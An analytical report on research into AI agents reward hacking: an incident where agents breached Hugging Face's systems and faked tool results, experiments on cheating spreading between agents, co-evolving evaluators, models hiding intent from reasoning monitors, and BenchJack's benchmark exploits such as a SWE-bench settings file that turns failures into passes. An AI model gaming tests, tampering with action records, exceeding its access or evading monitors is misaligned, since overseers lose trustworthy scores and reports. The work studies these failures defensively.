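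METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. A few refused to take part. Agents faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the fakes that METR found were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But they had begun to tamper with the record of their own actions, and many proposed safeguards depend on such records.

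An unusual weakness of METR's findings is that they rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. An unreleased OpenAI research model ran nearly all the others. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol because they could not read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, but it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

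According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitors, which check models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, did not run during the evaluation. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), writes that OpenAI had disabled monitoring intentionally. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Staff might not have acted on the alert, though. In late June, they traced an alert to agents using an earlier message board and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report.

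The agents also ran without the instructions and scaffold that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI later found in tests that adding them could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often deployed agents behave this way.

### Why so many agents joined

One explanation is that the agents influenced each other. An agent that knew the attack was out of bounds reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The timing also fits. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours after one agent confirmed a way in.

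OpenAI puts more weight on training. It trains its models to divide work among several agents and communicate through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to tasks they should have done alone. During training, some agents without the tool left notes for others to find, and training reinforced the behaviour. Training agents to cooperate may also make them too ready to take orders. One agent in the incident doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

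Anderson raises a third possibility, that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Its users would then have been unusually willing to cheat from the start. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

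The incident alone doesn't show how much each explanation contributed. METR analysed only agents that had used the board, so it could not compare them with agents that had the same tasks but never saw the board. The board must have influenced the choice of target, because hundreds of agents dropped other projects for the same one within hours. It is less clear that the board made them more willing to cheat.

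### Showing agents a teammate's cheat

To test influence directly, a researcher can take agents that rarely cheat and show some of them a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 preregistered experiments, fixing each design and analysis before collecting the data. The experiments covered six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

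The problems came from ImpossibleBench, so each included a faulty test that correct code fails. The instructions forbade agents from writing code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required. Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions the record labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

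| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat on the first | 70% |
| A new problem, after an empty record on the first | 32% |
| A network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
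| A network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

Vaid describes the 33% as cheating that emerged spontaneously in teams, but the team instructions included a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents given that sentence cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it, so being in a team was not the cause. Some agents may have taken the sentence as a statement of what the developer really wanted, even though it does not permit cheating and the instructions still included the rule against cheating.

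The difference between 94% and 4% probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. Both figures come from teams whose records contained real submissions from earlier rounds, and the members of each team worked on the same problem. A problem that tempted one agent to cheat would probably tempt its teammates too, whatever they saw in the record.

Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the record and changing only the number of accepted cheats in it.

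| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, and a single example produces most of it. Exposure to other agents can therefore make a model cheat much more often even if it wasn't looking for a way to cheat. Accepted cheats also made GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the ExploitGym incident, cheat more often. This makes the first explanation of the incident more plausible but doesn't rule out the others.

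### Why rejecting a cheat did not stop it

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission before it went into the record. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Adding a late correction, which said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and it also shows the agent working code that passes a test honest code fails. Even a rejected cheat shows the agent how to cheat, though it gives no permission. The sentence about acceptance supports the first explanation, because it raised cheating without showing anyone how to cheat. Another experiment, on single agents, supports the second, because a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Saying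 that the code came from an accepted teammate made no further difference there, which is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of permission.

Honest failures can also encourage cheating. When agents saw a record of six teammates whose honest code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The agents saw no cheating method to copy, but they may have inferred from the failures that honest work would not pass.

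Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. When the record showed a cheat without a label, a warning in the team's chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. A note placed in the record above an honest agent's code, rather than in the chat, made almost no difference.

Starting a new conversation removed most of the effect on new problems. The 70% and 32% in the table come from agents that solved both problems in one conversation, so the first problem was still part of the model's input. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Wiping memories similarly ended the collusion in Cahyono's study.

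### Spread through a network

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

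On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Whether a cheat spreads therefore depends heavily on the problem, and two problems are too few to show which outcome is more common.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* offers a way to think about this difference. In that study, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained models to fake passing test results and then showed their code to other models. They also derived a condition for a rare hack to become more common as agents learn from each other's passing solutions. Suppose each agent sees k earlier solutions. Let θ be the probability that it submits a successful hack after seeing exactly one, and u the probability that it passes when it has seen none. The share of hacks among passing solutions is then multiplied in each step by about

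R = kθ / u.

Suppose each agent sees k earlier solutions, and a small share x of earlier solutions are hacks. Then a share of about kx of the agents see a hack, and a fraction θ of those agents submit a hack that passes. If a share u of all agents pass, hacks make up about kxθ/u of the passing solutions. This equals Rx, where R = kθ/u. Hacks spread if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Suppose each agent sees five solutions and, when one of them is a hack, copies it 10% of the time. If agents can solve 80% of the tasks honestly, R is 0.63 and hacks become rarer. If they can solve only 25%, R is 2 and the share of hacks doubles at each step while hacks are rare. Honest solutions dilute the hacks, so the same agents can be safe on easy tasks and unsafe on hard ones. The formula assumes that agents see a random sample of passing solutions and never invent a hack themselves.

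Hu and colleagues studied chains of agents in which each agent learned from the one before. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. But on hard tasks, several chains kept hacking after the original cheater had gone, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of hack became much more common along the chain.

### Differences between models

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it was shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had noticed the problem. Every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models.

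Anthropic's models do not always resist bad examples better than OpenAI's. Hu and colleagues tested older models and found that OpenAI's resisted better. After seeing ten solutions from a model that faked its test results, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

The type of hack also mattered. Those solutions mostly used an extra file that changed how test results were reported, which looks like an ordinary part of a test setup. When the solutions instead used a command that ended the program early, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 18.6%. GPT-5.5 was less resistant than its first attempts suggested. When its first submission failed and it could try again, it hacked up to about a quarter of the time.

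### Copying as a form of selection

The spread of a cheat among agents resembles evolution. A cheat that passes stays visible, other agents reproduce it, and their versions vary. In Hu and colleagues' chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro, hacks increasingly came with comments that justified them, and the comments became more persuasive even though nobody had rewarded persuasiveness. Selection could explain this, since agents would copy a well-justified hack more often, but the model may also have elaborated the comments each time it rewrote the code.

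In evolutionary search, a program decides which variants have descendants. When agents read each other's work, each reader decides what to copy, and it can learn even from a rejected example. The reader's judgement can also be a safeguard, as it was with Claude Opus 5.5.

Copying does not require collusion, because agents can copy each other without coordinating. In Vaid's experiments, the cheater gained nothing when others copied it, and the copiers had no obligation to it. Penalties for secret agreements would not have helped, and a monitor that looked for suspicious messages might have found none. The ExploitGym agents copied each other's methods but also coordinated by assigning work, asking each other to wait and vetoing each other's plans.

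### Planted cheats and faulty tests

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the high rates apply only after a first cheat. A real team might never reach that point. If 7% of agents cheat alone on a faulty task, the chance that at least one in a team of 16 does so is 69%. But in an experiment with larger teams and an empty record, only 2 of 314 agents cheated, and at that rate the chance for a team of 16 is 10%. Both calculations treat the agents as independent, although agents with the same model and problem tend to behave alike.

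Every problem also had a test that honest code could not pass. On a sound task, an honest agent can succeed, so it has less reason to cheat, and its accepted solution gives other agents a good example. Vaid's rates therefore can't be applied to ordinary software work. They are more relevant where tests are wrong or tasks are impossible, which does happen by accident. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

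An instruction to stop and report flawed tests almost ended GPT-5's cheating on simple tasks, but it may not be enough. Most of Vaid's agents still cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, despite a similar instruction. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, which would give them a reason to be honest when no honest solution can pass.

### Shared archives in evolutionary search

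The archive in an evolutionary search records work that passed. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the most direct danger, which is that one hack with an inflated score could dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. The system it describes has a separate agent inspect each candidate's code, and bars any candidate that agent flags as a hack from becoming a parent.

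A hack can also displace genuine work. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which stored data a language model should discard. The search found a promising program at iteration 1,073 but did not keep it. At iteration 1,264, it produced a program that had altered code it was not supposed to change. The researchers discarded this program and were able to report the earlier one as their result only because they still had a copy.

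Barring hacks from becoming parents may be enough in a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a hack passes only to descendants. But if agents can read the whole archive, a hack can also reach unrelated lineages, and Vaid's results suggest that some agents would copy it even if it were labeled "rejected". The search should therefore also hide flagged hacks from the agents. Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread, but has not yet run that test.

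An archive that shows agents its highest-scoring solutions will show hacks more often than a random sample would, if hacks score highest. While hacks are rare, showing each one twice as often would double R in the formula. Hacks are especially likely to spread in searches on hard tasks, because few honest solutions exist at first, so hacks make up a larger share of the archive.

Closing the archive to all agents would prevent this kind of copying, but agents would lose much of the benefit of building on earlier work. In *AgentGA* (2026), which evolves the starting material given to coding agents, agents that inherited a parent's files won about two out of three contests against the best existing solution, while agents that started from scratch did worse as the search went on. Two of the inheriting agents beat their parent's score after changing the scoring protocol, and the researchers ruled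 them ineligible.

Vaid suggests a less demanding rule, marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This would block approval of cheats that fit only the visible tests, but not of cheats that also defeat the hidden ones, such as node 114's removal of markers. The rule also has to apply before other agents see the work, because most of them kept copying the cheat even after its approval was withdrawn.

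## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: evaluators that change along with the agents

Hidden tests, audits and mechanical checks protect a scoring rule but don't change it during the search, and a long search has time to find the rule's flaws. The Red Queen Gödel Machine instead replaces its evaluators during the search. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, trace the name to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis. Van Valen argued in 1973 that species evolve against each other rather than towards a fixed standard, and named the hypothesis after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

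### Checking the judge when nobody can check the work

A fixed evaluator stops being useful once the agents can satisfy it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob et al., first published in June 2026 and later revised) reports a search for agents that write scientific papers, using a reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to score the final writer. It agreed with human decisions on only 78% of real papers, so its approval is weak evidence that the writing was excellent. A reviewer that accepts everything also can't be used to determine which of two writers is better.

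There is no answer key for whether a newly written paper deserves acceptance, but a program can test an AI reviewer against human reviewers' decisions to accept or reject real papers. New mathematical proofs also lack an answer key, but people have graded many old ones. Iacob and colleagues call such a set of labelled examples an anchor. An anchor can't be used to score a writer directly, but comparing two reviewers' verdicts with its labels shows which reviewer is the better judge.

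### One cycle of the search

Each entry in the archive is a workspace shared by several agents, such as a paper writer and a paper reviewer, and a meta-agent that can edit all their code and its own. The search therefore produces new reviewers along with new writers. The program that runs the scoring is outside the workspace, and no agent can edit it.

Each cycle begins when the program freezes a copy of the current reviewer. This copy scores every writer until the next checkpoint, while the program scores the evolving reviewers against the anchor. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the search chooses parents by the success of an agent and its descendants. The meta-agent receives results from a separate training set and never those used for selection.

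At the checkpoint, the program compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers. It does not use their raw accuracy on the anchor. If a reviewer has judged S examples correctly and F wrongly, its score is the 5th percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F),

which is roughly the accuracy that the reviewer exceeds with 95% probability, given its record. A challenger with 5 correct answers out of 5 scores 0.61, and one with 80 out of 100 scores 0.73, so a short lucky streak doesn't win. The incumbent keeps its place in a tie.

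If a challenger wins, the program freezes it as the new evaluator and erases every score the old one gave. It keeps results that did not depend on the old evaluator, such as a coder's results on executable tests. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control run, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement (the correlation between old and new rankings stayed at 0.90 or higher), and replacements eventually stopped.

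Rescoring old agents takes a lot of compute, so checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. This keeps total rescoring below twice the search budget. In the main runs, which had 12,288 evaluations, the last checkpoint came at 8,192, and the final evaluator guided a third of the search. The drawback is that the evaluator stays fixed between checkpoints, and the gaps are longest late in the search, when the agents are most capable of exploiting it.

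Erasing scores also leaves the agents' code unchanged, so a writer that has found a trick still has it after the reviewer changes. If the same trick works on the new reviewer, the writer soon regains its high score.

### What the replacement rule guarantees

Let Q(e) be the true anchor score of evaluator e, meaning the score it would get if the program could measure it without error. Suppose the program's estimate for every candidate lies within η of that true score. The candidate with the highest estimate then satisfies

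Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

A new evaluator's true score can be at most 2η below that of the evaluator it replaces. Its true score is at most η below its estimate, its estimate is at least as high as the old evaluator's (otherwise it would not have won), and the old evaluator's estimate is at most η below its true score. If estimates can be wrong by 5 points, the new evaluator can be up to 10 points worse, which happens when its estimate is 5 points too high and the old evaluator's is 5 points too low. With perfect measurement, the score would rise at every replacement, so an anchor of N equally weighted examples would allow at most N replacements.

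The guarantee covers one replacement at a time, so small losses could add up over several. A larger limitation is that Q measures only agreement with the anchor's labels. An evaluator can score higher on the anchor without getting better at judging what the agents in the search produce.

This happened in the experiments on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software engineering tasks. An AI reviewer and the executable tests both judged the coders' patches, and the reviewer's anchor consisted of patches known to pass or fail. Iacob and colleagues later compared each reviewer's verdicts during the search with the test results. The table shows four of the seven reviewers that followed the original.

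| Reviewer, in order of appointment | Anchor score | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.22 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Fourth | 0.22 | 91.6% | 83.8% |
| Sixth | 0.36 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Seventh | 0.48 | 35.0% | 20.8% |

The sixth reviewer scored much higher on the anchor than the fourth but was no better at catching failing patches. Only the last reviewer rejected most of the failing patches, and it also rejected most of the passing ones. On 337 patches that it and an earlier reviewer had both judged, the average of its accuracy on passing patches and on failing ones was 64%, compared with 52% for its predecessors and 50% for guessing.

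### Coding gains that tests can confirm

The best coder from the DeepSWE search solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best coder from the baseline, a version of Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel search and fixed evaluators. Both used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The results were scored by running tests on the code, so the coder could not have raised its score by flattering a reviewer.

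The difference is small, however. The two coders solved 23 and 21 of the 28 held-out tasks, and 24 and 23 at the high reasoning setting. The Red Queen search also used more tokens before it produced its best coder, 587 million against 429 million for the baseline. Iacob and colleagues report one DeepSWE run of each. On the Polyglot programming exercises, the new method scored 71.7% against 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, although it used fewer tokens there.

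Changing the reviewer probably didn't produce the better DeepSWE coder either. The program had replaced the reviewer three times by the time this coder was created, but the reviewers up to then had accepted nearly everything, so they could hardly have steered the search. The later, stricter reviewers may have helped pick this coder out of the archive. The edit that created it let the coder add regression tests, which check that old features still work, and the baseline search had found the same idea on its own.

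### Papers that only AI reviewers have read

The largest reported gain is in paper writing, where no test can confirm it. Each writer produced 100 papers, and a panel of four AI reviewers decided whether to accept them.

| Reviewer | Papers accepted from the baseline writer | Papers accepted from the best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's | 1% | 5% |
| From Hyperagents | 12% | 40% |
| From the baseline search | 64% | 86% |
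| From the Red Queen search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The best writer appeared late in a long search, but an earlier writer that took about as many resources to produce as the baseline's already averaged 38.8%.

One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the writer, which is a conflict of interest, but leaving it out changes little, since the average still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%. A more serious problem is that the writers and all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5. The reviewers have different instructions and very different standards, with figures for the same papers ranging from 5% to 86%, but a weakness in the underlying model could affect all of them. Even a panel of different models does not guarantee protection, as Rentschler and Roberts found when they averaged the verdicts of four judges.

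How the papers were written is another reason for doubt. Each writer received the title and abstract of a real paper and wrote a full paper from them. The first writer was a single call to a language model, and none of the ten edits that Iacob and colleagues list as leading to the best version added a way to run experiments. Any measurement missing from the abstract must therefore have been left out or made up, and a reviewer that sees only the text can't easily tell an invented result from a real one.

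Some of the edits fixed faults, such as one that lost papers when they came out in the wrong format. Others set a longer target length or told the writer not to claim more than its evidence supported. The fixes and the more careful claims would raise acceptance without any hacking. The longer target is less reassuring, since length alone can raise a judge's score.

The writer learned to satisfy several reviewers on the panel, including some that were not used to select it, but this doesn't establish that its papers improved, because objective hacking could have produced the same results. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that no human experts scored the papers. We would learn much more from having a few experts compare the two writers' papers blind than from adding a fifth AI reviewer.

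### How far a small anchor can be trusted

The anchors for paper reviewing and proof grading each had 100 examples available for selection. A reviewer that is right 80% of the time will typically score within about 4 points of 80% on a test of 100 papers. If 20 equally good challengers took this test and their errors were independent, the best would score about 87% by luck alone. The cautious scoring rule does not correct for this, because it subtracts about the same amount from every challenger that has taken the same number of tests.

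Two features of the design limit the damage. The meta-agent never sees which anchor examples a reviewer got wrong, so it cannot write rules to fit them. The reported accuracy also comes from 100 additional papers not used in the search. On these, the Red Queen search's most accurate reviewer scored 84%, compared with 73% for the published Hyperagents reviewer and 63% for Sakana AI's, so its skill was not just luck on the anchor examples. But the baseline search, which never replaced its evaluator, produced a reviewer that scored 88%.

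The proof-grading results also leave it uncertain whether replacing the evaluator helps. In one set of experiments, the full method produced a grader that matched human grades exactly on 67.3% of proofs. A control search, which let the graders evolve but kept the evaluator guiding the search fixed, reached 65.7%. The margins of error were about 10 percentage points.

The paper anchor's coverage is probably a bigger weakness than overfitting. The anchor contains human-written papers, but during the search the reviewer judges AI-written ones. The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of the human-written test papers but 64% to 86% of the AI-written ones, depending on the writer. Its high accuracy on the anchor did not reveal this leniency.

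### Using the old reviewer's mistakes

Iacob and colleagues dealt with the leniency by adding what they call an adversarial pool. When a new reviewer takes over, the program collects the AI-written papers that the outgoing one had accepted. At later checkpoints, challengers earn credit for rejecting them. A challenger's score combines three rates:

½ × (share of good human papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of bad human papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of the pool rejected).

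Here "good" and "bad" refer to the human decisions in the anchor. The program uses the cautious estimate of each rate. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0 + ¼ + ¼ = ½, and one that accepts everything also scores ½. Rejecting everything therefore has no advantage over accepting everything, unlike in AgentBreeder, where blanket refusals won on the safety score.

The reviewer that won under this score accepted 32% of the human-written test papers and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones. The search had found both candidate sets of instructions early, and the pool changed which one won. The winning instructions are to reject papers with missing validation or overstated claims and not to be swayed by fluent writing alone.

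Equal acceptance rates may be unfair. If the AI-written papers have no real experiments behind them, a good reviewer should accept a far smaller share of them than of the human papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted. In the pool, every AI-written paper that the old reviewer accepted also counts as a mistake, even if some deserved to be accepted.

The stricter reviewer also rejected more human-written papers. The previous reviewer had accepted 42% of them with 84% accuracy, and the stricter one accepted 32% with 80% accuracy. Those figures imply that the number of good papers accepted fell from 38 to 31 out of 50, while the number of bad papers accepted fell from 4 to 1. An editor might accept that trade, but much of the added strictness affected human-written papers, which the pool was never meant to target.

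The program also rebuilds the pool at each replacement from the outgoing reviewer's mistakes. Older examples drop out, so a later reviewer could start accepting a trick that an earlier one had learned to reject. Keeping a sample from every past pool would be an easy precaution.

### A loop with no outside check

The anchor's importance is easier to see in a system without one. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to play three roles. A Proposer writes questions, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the questions and answers. Reinforcement learning then updates the model for all three roles at once.

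Half of the Solver's reward is the Judge's score, and the other half is for putting its answer in the right format. The Judge earns its maximum reward by giving exactly one score in the required format, whatever the score is, so it would lose nothing by giving every answer full marks. The three parts also share one set of weights, so training the Solver to earn high scores changes the Judge too.

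The Proposer's reward is the average of three scores, for the quality of its question, its difficulty and its format. Difficulty is 1 minus the Solver's average score, so an unsolvable question gets a high difficulty score. Suppose the Judge gives a nonsensical question 0.2 for quality and the answers to it 0.1. If the format is correct, the Proposer's reward is (0.2 + 0.9 + 1)/3, or 0.70. A good question with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.80 if the Solver scores 0.5 on it, but only 0.67 if the Solver scores 0.9. As the Solver improves, nonsensical questions can therefore start to earn more than good questions that the Solver finds easy. A filter keeps questions with a quality below 0.7 out of the Solver's training, but the Proposer still gets the reward for them, and the filter relies on the same Judge.

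The method nevertheless raised average accuracy on 22 benchmarks from 55.3% to 59.9% when training started from 967 real questions without answers, and to 58.5% when it started from 16 questions that the model had written. These benchmarks have known answers, so the gain was not an artifact of the Judge's scoring. Removing the quality filter lowered the result by 3.7 points. Chen and colleagues also found that poor prompts and settings could lead the Proposer to ask only for open-ended writing, after which the model did worse on most benchmarks.

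They report that models kept improving for more than 250 training steps, longer than in a similar earlier system. The models could still collapse later, as Rentschler and Roberts's self-judging model did.

### Agents and evaluators drifting together

Wang and colleagues, in their April 2026 survey of reward hacking, warn that updating the evaluator may not remove its blind spots. An agent and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle into what they call an "obfuscated equilibrium", in which the agent keeps hacking in ways the evaluator doesn't detect, and the scores no longer push either of them to change. They also describe a related experiment in which a monitor read models' reasoning for signs of cheating. Once training penalised what the monitor caught, models learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and continued to cheat.

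The survey recommends anchoring such loops in human preferences or making the evaluator compete against the agent. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does both, through its anchor and its adversarial pool. Multi-Agent Evolve has no anchor, and its Proposer and Solver compete only with each other, not with the Judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), another survey, likewise names feedback quality and independent validation as central constraints on self-improving systems.

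An anchor prevents drift only on the kinds of examples it contains. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the agent and its evaluator evolve in the same workspace under the same meta-agent, and most edits change code that they share. So they have many opportunities to develop shared tendencies that no anchor example tests.

The proof-writing results contain a possible sign of this. Three AI graders marked each prover's work on 20 Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, and a pipeline built by human engineers averaged 4.07. Without the grader from the Red Queen prover's own search, the prover's average fell to 4.03, and the human-built pipeline's was 4.08. That grader gave the Red Queen prover full marks on 12 of the 20 problems, while the other two did so on 8 and 9. All three graders gave the human-built pipeline full marks on 11.

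The grader had gained a rule to give credit for proofs that cite standard results briefly or differ from the reference solution, and this rule brought its grades closer to human grades. The prover may simply be writing correct proofs of this kind, which the other graders mark too harshly. Or it may have learned to skip steps that its grader no longer penalizes. The scores would look the same in either case, and with 20 problems the difference could also be chance.

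The searches so far may be too short for joint drift to become obvious. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a news article about the project, calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far the approach can scale. Longer searches would also give agents and evaluators more time to adapt to each other, so human checks should continue throughout. A mathematician could start by checking the 12 proofs that the prover's own grader rated perfect.

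## Testing the benchmarks themselves by red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a developer can use it to find flaws in a scoring rule before a search does. AgentBreeder's red mode looked for capable agents that behaved unsafely, while *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked benchmarks. Its system, BenchJack, has a coding agent try to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks tested and scored close to 100% on nine.

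### How BenchJack finds exploits

BenchJack runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works in three stages. It first reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where the scoring program uses something an agent under test could influence. It then checks for eight known classes of flaw and lists where each occurs. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official procedure, and improves it until it works on as many tasks as possible. The exploit may use only information and actions available to an agent under test, so it can't alter the benchmark before the run starts.

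Wang and colleagues had BenchJack target the score because a score is easy to verify. An AI agent that reports a flaw may be mistaken, but if a program scores 100% without attempting any tasks, the benchmark is certainly flawed.

A nine-line file is enough to exploit SWE-bench. The benchmark runs its tests in the same environment as the agent's changes. It first restores the known test files but leaves any new files the agent has added. The testing tool automatically loads one kind of settings file, so an agent can add one that turns every failure into a pass.

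| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can change the scoring | SWE-bench Verified keeps files that the agent has added |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the correct answers | NetArena's public code includes the answers to 5,000 questions |
| Running submissions as code | The scorer executes text that the agent wrote | AgentBench does this with some answers to database questions |
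| Open to instructions | An AI judge may read the agent's answer as part of its own instructions | WebArena does not mark where the answer begins and ends |
| Loose text matching | The scorer accepts the right word anywhere in an answer | A list of every number up to 999, plus "yes" and "no", passes many WebArena tasks |
| Faulty scoring logic | The scorer checks something other than success | MLE-bench does not treat a crash in its grader as a failure |
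| Trust in unverified output | The scorer accepts a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write to |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not need | One part of AgentBench runs with full administrator rights |

Several earlier cases fit these classes. Poor isolation let the GenProg variant delete the correct answers, and Wahi's contract agents found answers they could access. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scoring function relied on a log whose format node 114 could change.

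The main exploit on six of the ten benchmarks relied on trust in unverified output or poor isolation. BenchJack listed 219 flaws, but the total is a poor measure of how easy the benchmarks are to game. Most of the flaws affect either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task does more damage than dozens that each affect one. The list also includes flaws that may be harmless alone, such as internet access when nothing useful is online. Working exploits confirm some of the flaws, but the only evidence for the others is the coding agent's reading of the code.

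### Patching and attacking again

BenchJack can also help repair a benchmark. A second coding agent studies the exploit and the list of flaws, then patches the benchmark. BenchJack attacks the patched version, and the cycle repeats until BenchJack finds no working exploit or the remaining flaws need a redesign.

One round of patching stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again. The share of tasks it could hack fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly vulnerable. A patch can close one route from the agent to the scorer, but others remain as long as the two share an environment.

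Wang and colleagues continued for three rounds with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of tasks that BenchJack could hack fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. They describe the four as benchmarks without fatal design flaws, but chose them because the first patch had worked. The class of flaw also doesn't predict which benchmarks a patch can fix. The main flaws in SWE-bench Pro and FrontierSWE fell into the same two classes, but only SWE-bench Pro was among the four.

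A hack rate of zero means that BenchJack found no exploit, but another attacker might find one. Claude Code played both attacker and defender, so it could have missed the same exploit in both roles. The hack rate is also only a proxy for a benchmark's quality. A scorer that failed every submission would have a hack rate of zero but would be useless, so developers should check after each patch that correct solutions still pass.

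Wang and colleagues also turned the eight classes into a 30-question checklist for people who build benchmarks. One item is to run an agent that submits nothing and investigate any task on which it scores above zero. This check repeats Weimer's question about the empty program and has the same limit. It would not have exposed the hole in SWE-bench, because that exploit requires adding a file.

### Gameable benchmarks and honest scores

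BenchJack shows what an agent could do on a benchmark, but not whether any particular agent has done it. Its coding agent had instructions to cheat and could study the scoring code at length. An ordinary agent has a task to do and may never look for a flaw, or may notice one and not exploit it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, for example, solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks. An agent that routinely used the settings-file exploit would have scored close to 100%, so this agent did not use it routinely. It could still have cheated on a few tasks, and finding out would require reading its logs.

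Logs have revealed cheating in other cases. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. The US standards agency NIST describes a search of transcripts from 40 cybersecurity tasks whose solutions were online. The search found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution, one for o3, and none for nine other models that had the same opportunity.

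Newer models also cheat in only a minority of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to search transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for actions that were prohibited or outside the task's scope. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model attempted to cheat at least sometimes, with rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats such rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the models would have been less reliable, since they often didn't admit afterwards that they had cheated.

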